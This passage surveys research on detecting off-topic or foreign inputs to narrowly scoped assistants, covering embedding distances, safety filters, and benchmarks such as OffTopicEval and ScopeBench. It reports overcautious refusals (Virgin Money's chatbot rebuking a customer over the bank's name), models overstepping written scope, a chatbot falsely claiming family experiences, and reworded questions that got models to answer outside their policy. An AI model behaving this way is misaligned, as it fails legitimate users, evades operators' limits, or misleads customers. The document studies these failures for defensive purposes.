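Ren and colleagues measured distances inside the BBC summariser after it had learned from news articles. A company can also measure distances inside a general model that it keeps frozen, meaning unchanged. It runs some accepted messages through the model, stores their embeddings, and measures how far each new message's embedding is from them. If the company later changes its policy, it only has to add or remove examples.

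### Neighbours and averages

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new embedding to the k-th closest stored one. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the parcel company has stored six messages. Three about late deliveries are at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and three about customs fees are at (10, 0), (10, 2) and (9, 1). With k = 2, each stored message scores between 1.4 and 2, so the company might flag any new message that scores above 2.5. The table compares this local score with a global one, the Mahalanobis distance from a single bell curve fitted to all six messages.

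| New message | Position | Distance to second-nearest | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My parcel still isn't here" | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Request for a cover letter | (5, 1) | 4.0 | 0 |
| "Do you deliver live bees?" | (5, 6) | 6.4 | 37.5 |

The cover letter falls exactly at the mean of the six messages, so the bell curve rates it as perfectly typical. The neighbour score flags it because no stored message is near it. Both scores flag the question about bees because it resembles nothing in the store, even though it is a real delivery question. This kind of detector therefore needs examples from both the rare and common parts of a task.

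Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and many systems compare only their directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it ignores their lengths. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes experiments on LLaMA language models in which cosine distance worked very well. The survey attributes this to the models' embeddings being spread evenly in all directions. In some older models, the embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so the cosine distance between most texts is small.

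### Larger models

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether larger frozen models make better detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. Their global score was the Mahalanobis distance, which they computed much as Ren and colleagues had for the BBC summariser.

The detector ReSCOPED computes a local score with a small diffusion model trained to remove noise from the embeddings of familiar texts. The model's corrections show how steeply the density of familiar embeddings rises near a point and how sharply it curves there. ReSCOPED compares these two quantities and flags embeddings for which the result is unusual. It has about 8 million parameters and takes two minutes to train on one graphics processor.

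One test used CLINC150, the near-OOD collection of requests to digital assistants. The other used film reviews from SST as the familiar texts and texts from unrelated collections as the foreign ones. The table gives the AUROC for BERT, a small model from 2018, and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025.

| Frozen model | CLINC150, global | CLINC150, local | Film reviews, global | Film reviews, local |
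|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On CLINC150, both scores rose with model size, and the largest Qwen3 beat the 0.821 scored by the best method that fine-tuned BERT on familiar requests. On film reviews, however, BERT with a single bell curve did better than any of the Qwen3 models, and scaling mainly helped the local detector catch up.

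Barkley and colleagues found the same convergence on images. Their familiar data was 200 categories of photograph, and their foreign data was two collections of other categories, chosen to be hard to distinguish from the familiar ones. The gap between the detectors' average AUROCs shrank from 0.093 in the smallest model to 0.037 and then 0.005 in larger ones, while the bell-curve detector's average rose from 0.707 to 0.887. With a strong enough model, a developer may not need a complicated detector.

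An AUROC of 0.903 still leaves many mistakes. The area under the precision-recall curve for the foreign CLINC150 requests was only 0.683, so catching most of them would also mean flagging many genuine requests. The largest language model in the study was also small by 2026 standards. But ReSCOPED took only 5.4 milliseconds to score an embedding from the largest Qwen3.

### Acceptable prompts as the task

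A developer can also define the task as everything a general assistant should answer. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter called T3 that treats harmful prompts as foreign. It learned only from acceptable prompts, about 40,000 of them, taken from public collections of instructions. Most safety filters learn from examples of harm, so they can miss kinds of harm that their developers did not foresee.

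T3 embeds each prompt with three models and computes four measures from each embedding. Two of these use a ball around each accepted prompt that extends to its k-th nearest accepted neighbour. "Precision" indicates whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and "density" reflects how many it falls inside. The other two use a ball around the new prompt that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. "Recall" is the share of accepted prompts inside that ball, and "coverage" indicates whether the ball contains any accepted prompts. A standard one-class method then learns which combinations of the twelve numbers are normal for accepted prompts.

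The table compares T3 with a plain nearest-neighbour score. The last column shows the share of safe prompts that T3 flagged at the threshold where it caught 95% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful text | Neighbour score, AUROC | T3, AUROC | Safe prompts T3 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (social media posts) | 0.803 | 0.994 | 2% |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 0.800 | 0.968 | 17% |
| AdvBench (instructions) | 0.425 | 0.958 | 17% |
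| HarmBench (instructions) | 0.560 | 0.810 | 59% |
| MaliciousInstruct (instructions) | 0.379 | 0.759 | 68% |
| BeaverTails (questions and instructions) | 0.221 | 0.608 | 88% |
| XSTest (questions) | 0.450 | 0.580 | 88% |

T3 was very good at recognising abusive posts and comments, but these differ from the accepted prompts in form as well as content. T3 might well flag a harmless post about the weather too, because that is not an instruction to an assistant either. Harmful questions and instructions have the same form as the accepted prompts, and T3 did much worse on most of them. The plain neighbour score often ranked them as more typical than acceptable prompts. DuoGuard, a filter trained on harmful examples, scored 0.853 on BeaverTails and 0.842 on XSTest. On these two collections, a second version of T3 scored 0.728 and 0.679, better than the version in the table but worse than DuoGuard.

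T3's results also depend on which other prompts arrive at the same time. Suppose there are 20,000 accepted prompts and 1,000 new ones from the same source, and k is 5. Each accepted prompt is equally likely to have any rank by distance from a given new prompt, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of falling inside that prompt's ball, which should therefore contain about 100 accepted prompts. But if the new prompts include hundreds of similar abusive comments, each of these comments has close neighbours among the others, so its ball is small and probably contains no accepted prompts.

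But if one abusive comment arrives among 999 ordinary requests, its ball must expand to contain five of those requests. It will then also contain about 100 accepted prompts, and recall will look normal. Ganguly and colleagues measured how much the comparison between new prompts contributes. On four collections, T3 flagged between 0.1% and 1.6% of safe prompts when it used all four measures, and between 21% and 35% when it used only precision and density. A service that receives an occasional foreign message would probably see results closer to the second range.

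Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate preferred from rejected replies in hh-rlhf, a collection of human judgements about assistants' answers. No method did much better than chance, because the two replies in a pair often differ by only a few words and even the preferred ones contain profanity. But nearly every method was close to perfect when the accepted texts were mathematics problems and the foreign ones were about philosophy, literature or cooking. Distance therefore worked well for separating texts by subject, but failed when similar texts had to be separated by human judgement.

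T3 did distinguish 46 harmful requests, reworded as a student's innocent questions, from accepted prompts, with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the rewording itself left unusual patterns. But the accepted prompts all came from one collection, so the result may partly reflect differences in style.

### Following features through the layers

Distances give a developer little idea of why a message looks foreign. The individual coordinates of an embedding are hard to interpret because a model stores many concepts in overlapping combinations of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that makes them easier to read. It rewrites a vector h as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original vector from that list. Training minimises

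‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ × Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The entries that remain are called features, and many match a recognisable concept, such as company acquisitions.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer for Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For each text and layer, they averaged the features over all tokens, removed those that are common in text of every kind, and kept the ten strongest. They then counted how often each feature in one layer was followed by each feature in the next, using only texts from the task. The estimated probability that feature j follows feature i is

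p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + α × D)

Here C(i, j) is how many times the pair (i, j) occurred, N(i) is how many pairs began with i, D is the number of features, and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. A text's score is the average of −log p over all its pairs, so unfamiliar transitions raise the score.

Suppose α is 1, D is 16,000, and a feature for acquisitions began 1,000 pairs in business news. If a feature for financial results followed it in 40 of those pairs, that transition has a probability of 41/17,000 and a score of 6.0. If it never followed, the transition would have a probability of 1/17,000 and a score of 9.7.

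Shaheen and Mendelson compared this method with the likelihood ratio between a general and a fine-tuned model. When the familiar texts were newsgroup posts and the foreign ones came from other collections, the ratio did better every time, with AUROCs above 0.99, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for feature transitions. The near-OOD results were less one-sided. In the AG News test, one of the four news categories was familiar and the other three were foreign. The table gives the average over the four choices of familiar category.

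| Collection | Transitions, 2 billion parameters | Transitions, 9 billion | Ratio, 2 billion | Ratio, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

Transitions were much better than the ratio at separating one news subject from another, the kind of comparison on which Arora and colleagues found that perplexity did poorly. Transitions did worst on CLINC150 with the smaller model. Shaheen and Mendelson argue that the dataset's 150 kinds of request are narrower than the autoencoder's features, so requests inside and outside the task activate much the same features.

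Some of the errors on AG News are debatable, since a human editor might have made them too. A detector trained on business news accepted an article about Intel's higher profit and sales, which was labeled as science and technology. Another detector, trained on science and technology news, accepted an article about Microsoft's messaging software, which was labeled as business.

The features are a less reliable guide to why these articles passed. For the Microsoft article, two of the listed transitions lead to a feature labelled as being about electrons and superconductivity. Shaheen and Mendelson also selected the transitions that added most to the anomaly score, although they were trying to explain a low score.

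### Unusual features and foreign origin

Li and colleagues object to this whole approach. They argue that distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a classifier's uncertainty measures how clearly one known label fits better than the others, but neither measures whether the input came from another source. So they expect even the best version of either score to miss some inputs from other sources, because such inputs can have ordinary features and an obvious label.

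To demonstrate this, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was about 95% accurate, but when they used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require features that separate cats from dogs, so the classifier placed dogs and cats in almost the same region.

A classifier's uncertainty can be a misleading sign of whether an input is foreign to its training data. One classifier trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. A classifier may also be uncertain about a familiar photograph that contains several objects, because any of them could be the right label. In tests by Li and colleagues, uncertainty distinguished such photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

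Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the error any distance could remove. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and extracted the features of familiar and foreign images. They then trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both and tested it on new ones. The oracle had a large advantage, because a normal detector has no foreign examples to learn from, but it still made errors on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is somewhat too strong, since a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

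The oracle also outperformed Mahalanobis distance, so some of the features contained useful information that the distance did not exploit. Suppose embeddings have 100 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and foreign inputs differ only by a shift of 4 in one of them. A detector using only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.995. Mahalanobis distance combines all 100, and the random variation in the other 99 lowers the AUROC to about 0.77.

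Choosing the best set of directions for each foreign collection raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others. A developer therefore can't choose the right directions without knowing what foreign inputs to expect.

Li and colleagues also criticise detectors that, like Bishop's test, use one model's probability instead of a likelihood ratio. They say a more accurate model can even make such a detector worse. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data is centred on 0, and flagging points to which it gives low probability yields an AUROC of 0.86. If the model's centre moves far to the left, it describes the familiar data very badly, but its probabilities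 now fall steadily from left to right across the data and the AUROC rises to 0.92. The perfect model does worse because it gives points at −2 and 2 the same probability, although a point at −2 is more likely to be familiar.

The level of detail a model learns also affects which inputs a detector flags. If a model learns the frequencies of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, and dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detector based on that model would flag nearly every dog as suspicious, even though dogs make up half the familiar data. Li and colleagues recommend modelling only the distinctions that matter for the application, but concede that these can be hard to specify.

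### From image classifiers to language models

Li and colleagues ran almost all their experiments on images. In their only language test, the model BART predicted whether one sentence followed from another. Thresholds on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions, which is no better than chance, and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering collection. These results support the objection to uncertainty, but they don't test distance inside a general language model.

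The dog example probably applies only weakly to language models. A classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't need to represent the features that distinguish dogs. A language model that didn't distinguish a parcel enquiry from a cover letter would predict the next words of both badly, so pretraining encourages it to represent subjects that no particular task needs. The CLINC150 results fit this explanation, because the same simple bell curve separated requests better as the frozen model grew, although no model had trained on the task.

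Li and colleagues anticipated the reply that larger models might do better. They tested image models up to DINOv2 ViT-G, which was pretrained on a vast collection of web images. On the hardest comparison, the oracle's error was still above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did much worse. Barkley and colleagues used a newer family of image models and also found errors on hard comparisons. The two sets of results are compatible, since a larger model can make foreign inputs look more unusual even though distance still measures only unusualness. The local and global detectors converge, but this doesn't settle the dispute either, because both could be making the same mistakes.

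For language, larger models improve detection, but unevenly. Ganguly and colleagues tested a detector based on several bell curves with embedding models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC over six collections of abusive text rose from 0.665 to 0.711 to 0.736, which is still poor. Shaheen and Mendelson found that the larger Gemma model did better on CLINC150 but worse on the other three near-OOD collections. The autoencoders and the choice of only ten features may be responsible, so this is weak evidence about the model itself.

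The objection about irrelevant features applies fully to language models. A parcel enquiry in Welsh may be far from every stored message, although the company would want to answer it. The company's policy forbids answering questions about where someone else's parcel is, but such a question may be very close to the stored messages. A larger model may represent both differences more clearly, but distance from accepted examples doesn't show which of them matters to the company.

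A classifier trained on past off-topic messages could learn which differences matter, but only if future off-topic messages resemble the past ones. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea by training an image classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for foreign inputs whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as foreign but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Similarly, a parcel company's classifier trained on off-topic requests for cover letters and code would probably catch a request for a poem, but it might miss a question about a delayed train.

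## Assistants given a narrow job by written instructions

A company can also define its assistant's job in words. The parcel company might use a system prompt to instruct a general model to answer only questions about deliveries, and the model processes the prompt with each customer's message. A question about a delayed train is off-topic under this policy even if nobody has collected an example of one. The company doesn't have to fine-tune a model or store embeddings, but it relies on the model to judge, while writing its reply, whether the message belongs to the task.

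Fluency helps little with this judgement, because a general model can easily predict almost any ordinary request and carry out most of them well. Suppose a careers service uses the same model as the parcel company. The careers service needs a measure that rates a request for a cover letter as less foreign than a question about a late parcel, and the parcel company needs the opposite. Input perplexity depends only on the message and the model, so it ranks the two messages the same way for both companies and must be wrong for one of them.

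In principle, a likelihood ratio could account for the policy by comparing a message's probability with and without the system prompt before it. But developers usually train chat models to predict replies, not users' messages. MetaMath's scores for everyday questions showed how unreliable a ratio can be when a model hasn't learned to predict the text it scores.

### A test with 21 assistants

Arora and colleagues assumed in 2021 that users rarely give a system the wrong task. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when users do. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt describes the assistant's role, lists what it may and may not do, supplies a standard reply for anything else, and gives examples of good answers and refusals. The instructions are fairly thorough, so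 a vague policy is unlikely to explain failures.

Each assistant received 50 questions that belonged to its job. GPT-5 wrote them, and three people checked them against the policy and kept only those that all three considered in-domain. Every assistant also received the same 3,351 off-topic factual questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. For the last part of the test, another language model reworded each MMLU question to look relevant to the assistant's job while still asking for the same information. An automatic check found that almost 99% of the reworded questions kept their original content.

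The score, which Lei and colleagues call operational safety, is

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Here A is the percentage of in-domain questions that the assistant accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and reworded off-topic questions. Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of in-domain questions and refused 69.73% of the plain off-topic ones but only 4.21% of the reworded ones. R is therefore (69.73 + 4.21)/2 = 36.97, and the score is

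2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93

An ordinary average of A and R would be 68.3. This formula, the harmonic mean, gives a result closer to the lower of the two. An assistant that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0.

The table shows results in English for some of the models. The first six are closed models, available only through their developers' services, and the rest have downloadable weights.

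| Model | Score | In-domain accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Reworded off-topic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |
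| Mistral 24B | 79.96 | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 77.77 | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.33 | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.93 | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23.84 | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 |

Most of these models recognised a plain exam question as off-topic, but many of them answered the same question once it was reworded to resemble their job. Qwen-3 235B refused more than 99% of the plain questions and answered over 70% of the reworded ones. The rewording also moved the questions' embeddings closer to those of in-domain questions, so a detector based on distance might have made similar mistakes. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain questions and refused most of the reworded ones, and the paper doesn't explain why.

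Larger models generally did better, but not consistently. Qwen-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 79.28, slightly more than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen-3 235B. Language also mattered. Qwen-3 235B refused 61.57% of the reworded questions in Hindi, more than twice its rate in English.

One mistake can lead to others in the same conversation. Lei and colleagues had models acting as the human-resources helper answer a reworded off-topic question, then asked them another question. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% on plain questions and from 68.92% to 2.79% on reworded ones. The off-topic answer becomes part of the text that the model continues, which probably makes another such answer more likely. The initial 68.92% is far above the model's average of 4.21% across all 21 assistants, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the job and how the prompt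 describes it.

The test includes no questions near the boundary of each job, such as one about where a neighbour's parcel is. Exam questions are far from banking or medical scheduling, and rewording them changes their appearance but not their meaning.

### Reasoning and reminders

Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Thinking raised the English score for two sizes and lowered it for five, even though it gives the model a chance to check the policy. The 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 65.10 to 88.64, and its refusals of reworded questions rose from 23.95% to 93.10%. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 71.61 to 34.17, and its refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from 96.52% to 37.91%.

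Lei and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to justify answering. That could be true of the models that got worse, but it doesn't explain why two others improved so much. Differences in how developers trained the models to reason may matter more than the reasoning itself.

The team also tried adding a reminder after each user's question. They told the model either to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, which should strip away misleading context, or to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt.

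| Model | Reminder | In-domain accepted (%) | Reworded off-topic refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 99.62 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| | Simplify the question | 91.43 | 37.09 | 77.25 |
| | Focus on the system prompt | 98.29 | 85.43 | 94.99 |
| GPT-5 | None | 99.05 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| | Simplify the question | 98.40 | 74.52 | 92.17 |
| | Focus on the system prompt | 98.19 | 73.36 | 91.89 |
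| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 96.67 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
| | Simplify the question | 81.93 | 70.56 | 83.57 |
| | Focus on the system prompt | 56.57 | 93.81 | 71.44 |
| Gemma-3 27B | None | 73.71 | 18.21 | 63.78 |
| | Simplify the question | 92.66 | 19.46 | 57.50 |
| | Focus on the system prompt | 37.14 | 69.30 | 51.19 |

For Llama-3.3, adding a one-sentence reminder fixed most of the problem while barely reducing acceptance of in-domain questions. The model could evidently distinguish the reworded questions from in-domain ones, but it didn't reliably refuse them without the reminder. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of the questions it was supposed to answer, and Gemma-3 refuse 63%. The effect on in-domain questions also varied by language. With the reminder, Mistral 24B accepted slightly more of them in English, but its acceptance rate fell from 75.43% to 30.48% in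 Chinese and from 66.57% to 18.57% in Hindi.

A company that tested the reminder only on off-topic questions would have seen all of these models improve. It would also have to test genuine questions in every language its customers use.

Lei and colleagues also tried changing a model's internal vectors while it processes a question. They ran the same in-domain questions under the normal policy and under a reversed one, then used the difference between the resulting vectors to push the model towards the normal policy. In six tests on three small models, the score rose by 2.6 to 17.1 points, but the best layer and strength for the push differed from test to test.

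### Requests that are partly allowed

Developers have replaced all the closed models in that test with newer ones. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models on company policies and looked at a harder kind of request. A customer might write, "My parcel arrived smashed. How do I claim, and could I sue the sender?" The parcel company would want the assistant to explain the claims procedure and decline to give legal advice. Task membership here applies to each part of the message, so it would be wrong to answer everything or refuse everything.

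The team generated 30 fictional companies with a total of 882 rules, and 900 requests that each involved at least two of those rules. For every request, the team wrote down in advance what the reply must include and avoid. A reply counted as an error if it left out anything required or included anything forbidden.

Liu and colleagues also tested five of the models on the same rules one at a time. Error rates were between 2.4% and 4.2% on these simpler requests, and between 15.9% and 49.3% when one reply had to satisfy several rules. Longer requests had about the same error rate as shorter ones, so length alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

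The table gives the error rates on the mixed requests, with separate columns for two of the four types. In one type, the assistant should answer only part of the request. In the other, it must check something first, such as the customer's identity.

| Model | All mixed requests (%) | Answer only part (%) | Check first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.89 | 13.19 | 17.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.33 | 14.29 | 26.26 |
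| GLM-5.1 | 25.33 | 19.51 | 39.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.00 | 21.15 | 35.75 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.89 | 24.73 | 39.66 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.89 | 37.91 | 48.04 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 43.89 | 37.36 | 56.98 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 46.67 | 40.93 | 56.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.33 | 46.43 | 49.72 |

In most failures, the assistant either gave the useful information along with something forbidden, or withheld both. It could also refuse in one sentence and then provide the forbidden content anyway, so a test that only checks for refusals would count some bad replies as good.

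Liu and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates don't show how often customers would meet an error. When they gave the question-writing model only the raw policies, two test models made errors on 4% of its requests, compared with 32% for the full method. But the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the models probably did worse on the difficult requests than the table shows.

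Mixed requests are common in practice. In 1,000 exchanges with deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and these produced errors about three times as often as the others. The team also wrote 90 difficult requests for the public chatbots of three American cities, Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. The chatbots answered 44 of them incorrectly.

Newer models also differ widely in how well they respect limits on their actions. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models tasks and a written scope restricting what they could do. The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher on the tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed within scope 35.6 points more often, but across all eight models, the more capable ones didn't reliably stay within scope more often. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model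 will keep to its policy.

### Questions that the documents cannot answer

Many company assistants search a collection of documents before they reply and base the answer on what they find. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, creates another kind of boundary, because a document can cover the exact subject of a question without containing the answer.

Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, developed a way to produce such questions automatically:

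1. A language model extracts a list of factual claims from a news article.
2. A program hides about a third of the claims, and the model guesses them from the rest of the list without seeing the article. The program repeats this for the other two thirds, usually for several rounds.
3. The model deletes every guess that the article or the original list supports, then writes a short question about each remaining guess.
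4. The model discards any question that the article can answer after all.

Suppose an article reports that a ferry ran aground at dawn with 40 passengers and that nobody was hurt. If the program hides the number of passengers, the model might guess that a helicopter took everyone off the ferry. That guess leads to the question "How many trips did the helicopter make?" This sounds like a natural question about the accident, but the article never mentions a helicopter.

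Peng and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 news articles from January to September 2024. The collection contains about 10,200 unanswerable questions and 9,100 answerable ones, both averaging 16 words. People who checked 216 of the questions agreed with the automatic label for 94.9% of them. Most of the articles appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so the models couldn't answer from memory. A good reply to an unanswerable question points out that the article lacks the information, while a bad one invents an answer, such as a number of helicopter trips.

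Distance is unlikely to identify these questions, because retrieval systems often choose a document for how close its embedding is to the question's. Perplexity probably wouldn't help much, since the same model wrote both kinds of question. The assistant has to compare the information requested with the information in the document.

Peng and colleagues call these questions out-of-scope, but a question that a document doesn't answer may still be within a company's policy. "Do you deliver live bees?" belongs to the parcel company's task even if none of its help pages mention bees. The assistant should admit that it doesn't know and pass the question to an employee. If the company treated every unanswerable question as off-topic, the assistant would reject this one as unrelated to delivery, even though it is about delivery.

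### What went wrong in deployed assistants

In June 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched a web tool that turned three or more leftover ingredients into a recipe (PAK'nSAVE, *Savey Meal-bot*, 2023). Some people entered household chemicals instead. Newshub (2023) reported that the tool had produced recipes for a sandwich with ant poison and for an "aromatic water mix" of ammonia and bleach, to be served chilled. Mixing these two chemicals releases toxic chloramine gas.

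This was a failure of task membership. The supermarket had designed the tool for food and told Newshub that its safeguards included rules against items that "aren't ingredients". But "ammonia" and "bleach" are ordinary words, and a list of them has the same form as a list of vegetables. Because the tool accepted only lists of ingredients, the company could have checked each item against a catalogue of foods, though this would have rejected some unusual ingredients. An assistant that accepts free text has no such simple check. The supermarket retired the tool in March 2025, after it had created about 88,300 recipes.

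In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the same website correctly ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

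The fault was the chatbot's wrong answer to a question about bereavement fares. That question clearly belongs to an airline assistant's job, so even a perfect off-topic detector would have let it through. Lei and colleagues suggest that failing to refuse harmless off-topic questions may be a warning sign of the kind of liability seen in this case, but their test doesn't measure whether answers to on-topic questions are correct. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release and the Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its system.

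The same kind of error still happens. According to the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), a car dealership's chatbot offered a customer too much for his car, apparently matching the balance of his loan. The dealership withdrew the offer, then honoured it after media attention. Pricing used cars is well within a dealership's business, so the error was in the answer.

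*PersonaChatBench* (2026), which uses simulated users with different personalities and needs, suggests that current models are far from handling every conversation within their job well. The assistant completed the task and met the user's critical needs in 3,912 of 9,683 conversations (about 40%). In another 2,720, it completed the task but did not meet those needs. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, met the test's standard for users' needs in 66.3% of conversations.

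The clothing retailer Gap provides a clearer example of failed membership. In December 2025, The Information reported that the software company Sierra had apologised to Gap because the retailer's shopping chatbot had answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra blamed a "bad actor". But Chai reports in *The Gap incident*, a post on another software company's website, that people simply asked off-topic questions and that Sierra admitted to misconfiguring the chatbot's safeguards.

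A journalist at The Information then tried other companies' chatbots. One from Glean, which sells search software, recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people. Another, from the software company AutoRabit, gave advice on doses of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. All these questions were outside the chatbots' jobs, but bad advice about a drug could hurt somebody, while the party advice is mostly funny.

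Chipotle's ordering assistant answered programming questions, which caused the company only minor embarrassment. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that Chipotle has since fixed the problem, which could have become expensive because the company was paying for the computation. The article also reports that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was still doing unrelated work for users that month.

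A membership check on the input can miss the main problem when the input is normal but the reply goes off-topic. This happened in February 2026, when Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its mother. The AI Incident Database's *Woolworths "Angry Mother" AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026) records that Olive falsely claimed to have family experiences. Customers hadn't asked about its family, and CX Foundation reports that the company traced the remarks to attempts to make Olive more personable.

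The other incident involved a real parcel company, DPD. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) recounts how a customer tried to locate a missing parcel in January 2024 and got no help from the company's chatbot. The customer then asked it to write a poem criticising DPD and to swear, and it did both. A stricter policy could have prevented the poem, but the chatbot had already failed at its task, and the customer might never have asked for the poem if the chatbot had found the parcel.

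### The cost of refusing customers

A chatbot that refuses a genuine customer attracts less attention than one that swears, but the refusal can be the worse error. In January 2025, a customer asked Virgin Money's chatbot about merging ISAs, a type of British savings account. The chatbot reprimanded the customer for using the word "Virgin", according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. The question was about the bank's business, and the word was part of the bank's name. The chatbot apparently reacted to that one word and ignored the question.

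In October 2026, New York City's consumer protection department proposed new rules for customer service. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public comment from someone who had spent over four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system while trying to leave information the pharmacy had requested to fill a prescription. A system can fail a legitimate user without formally refusing, by keeping the conversation going without letting the person finish the task.

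The operational safety score weights acceptance and refusal equally, but most companies receive far more genuine questions than off-topic ones. Suppose again that 100 of the parcel company's 10,000 messages are plainly off-topic, and that models behave as they did in the tests by Lei and colleagues.

| Model | Score | Genuine customers refused | Off-topic requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 19 | 5 |
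| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 94 | 2 |
| Mistral 24B | 79.96 | 2,659 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.93 | 38 | 30 |

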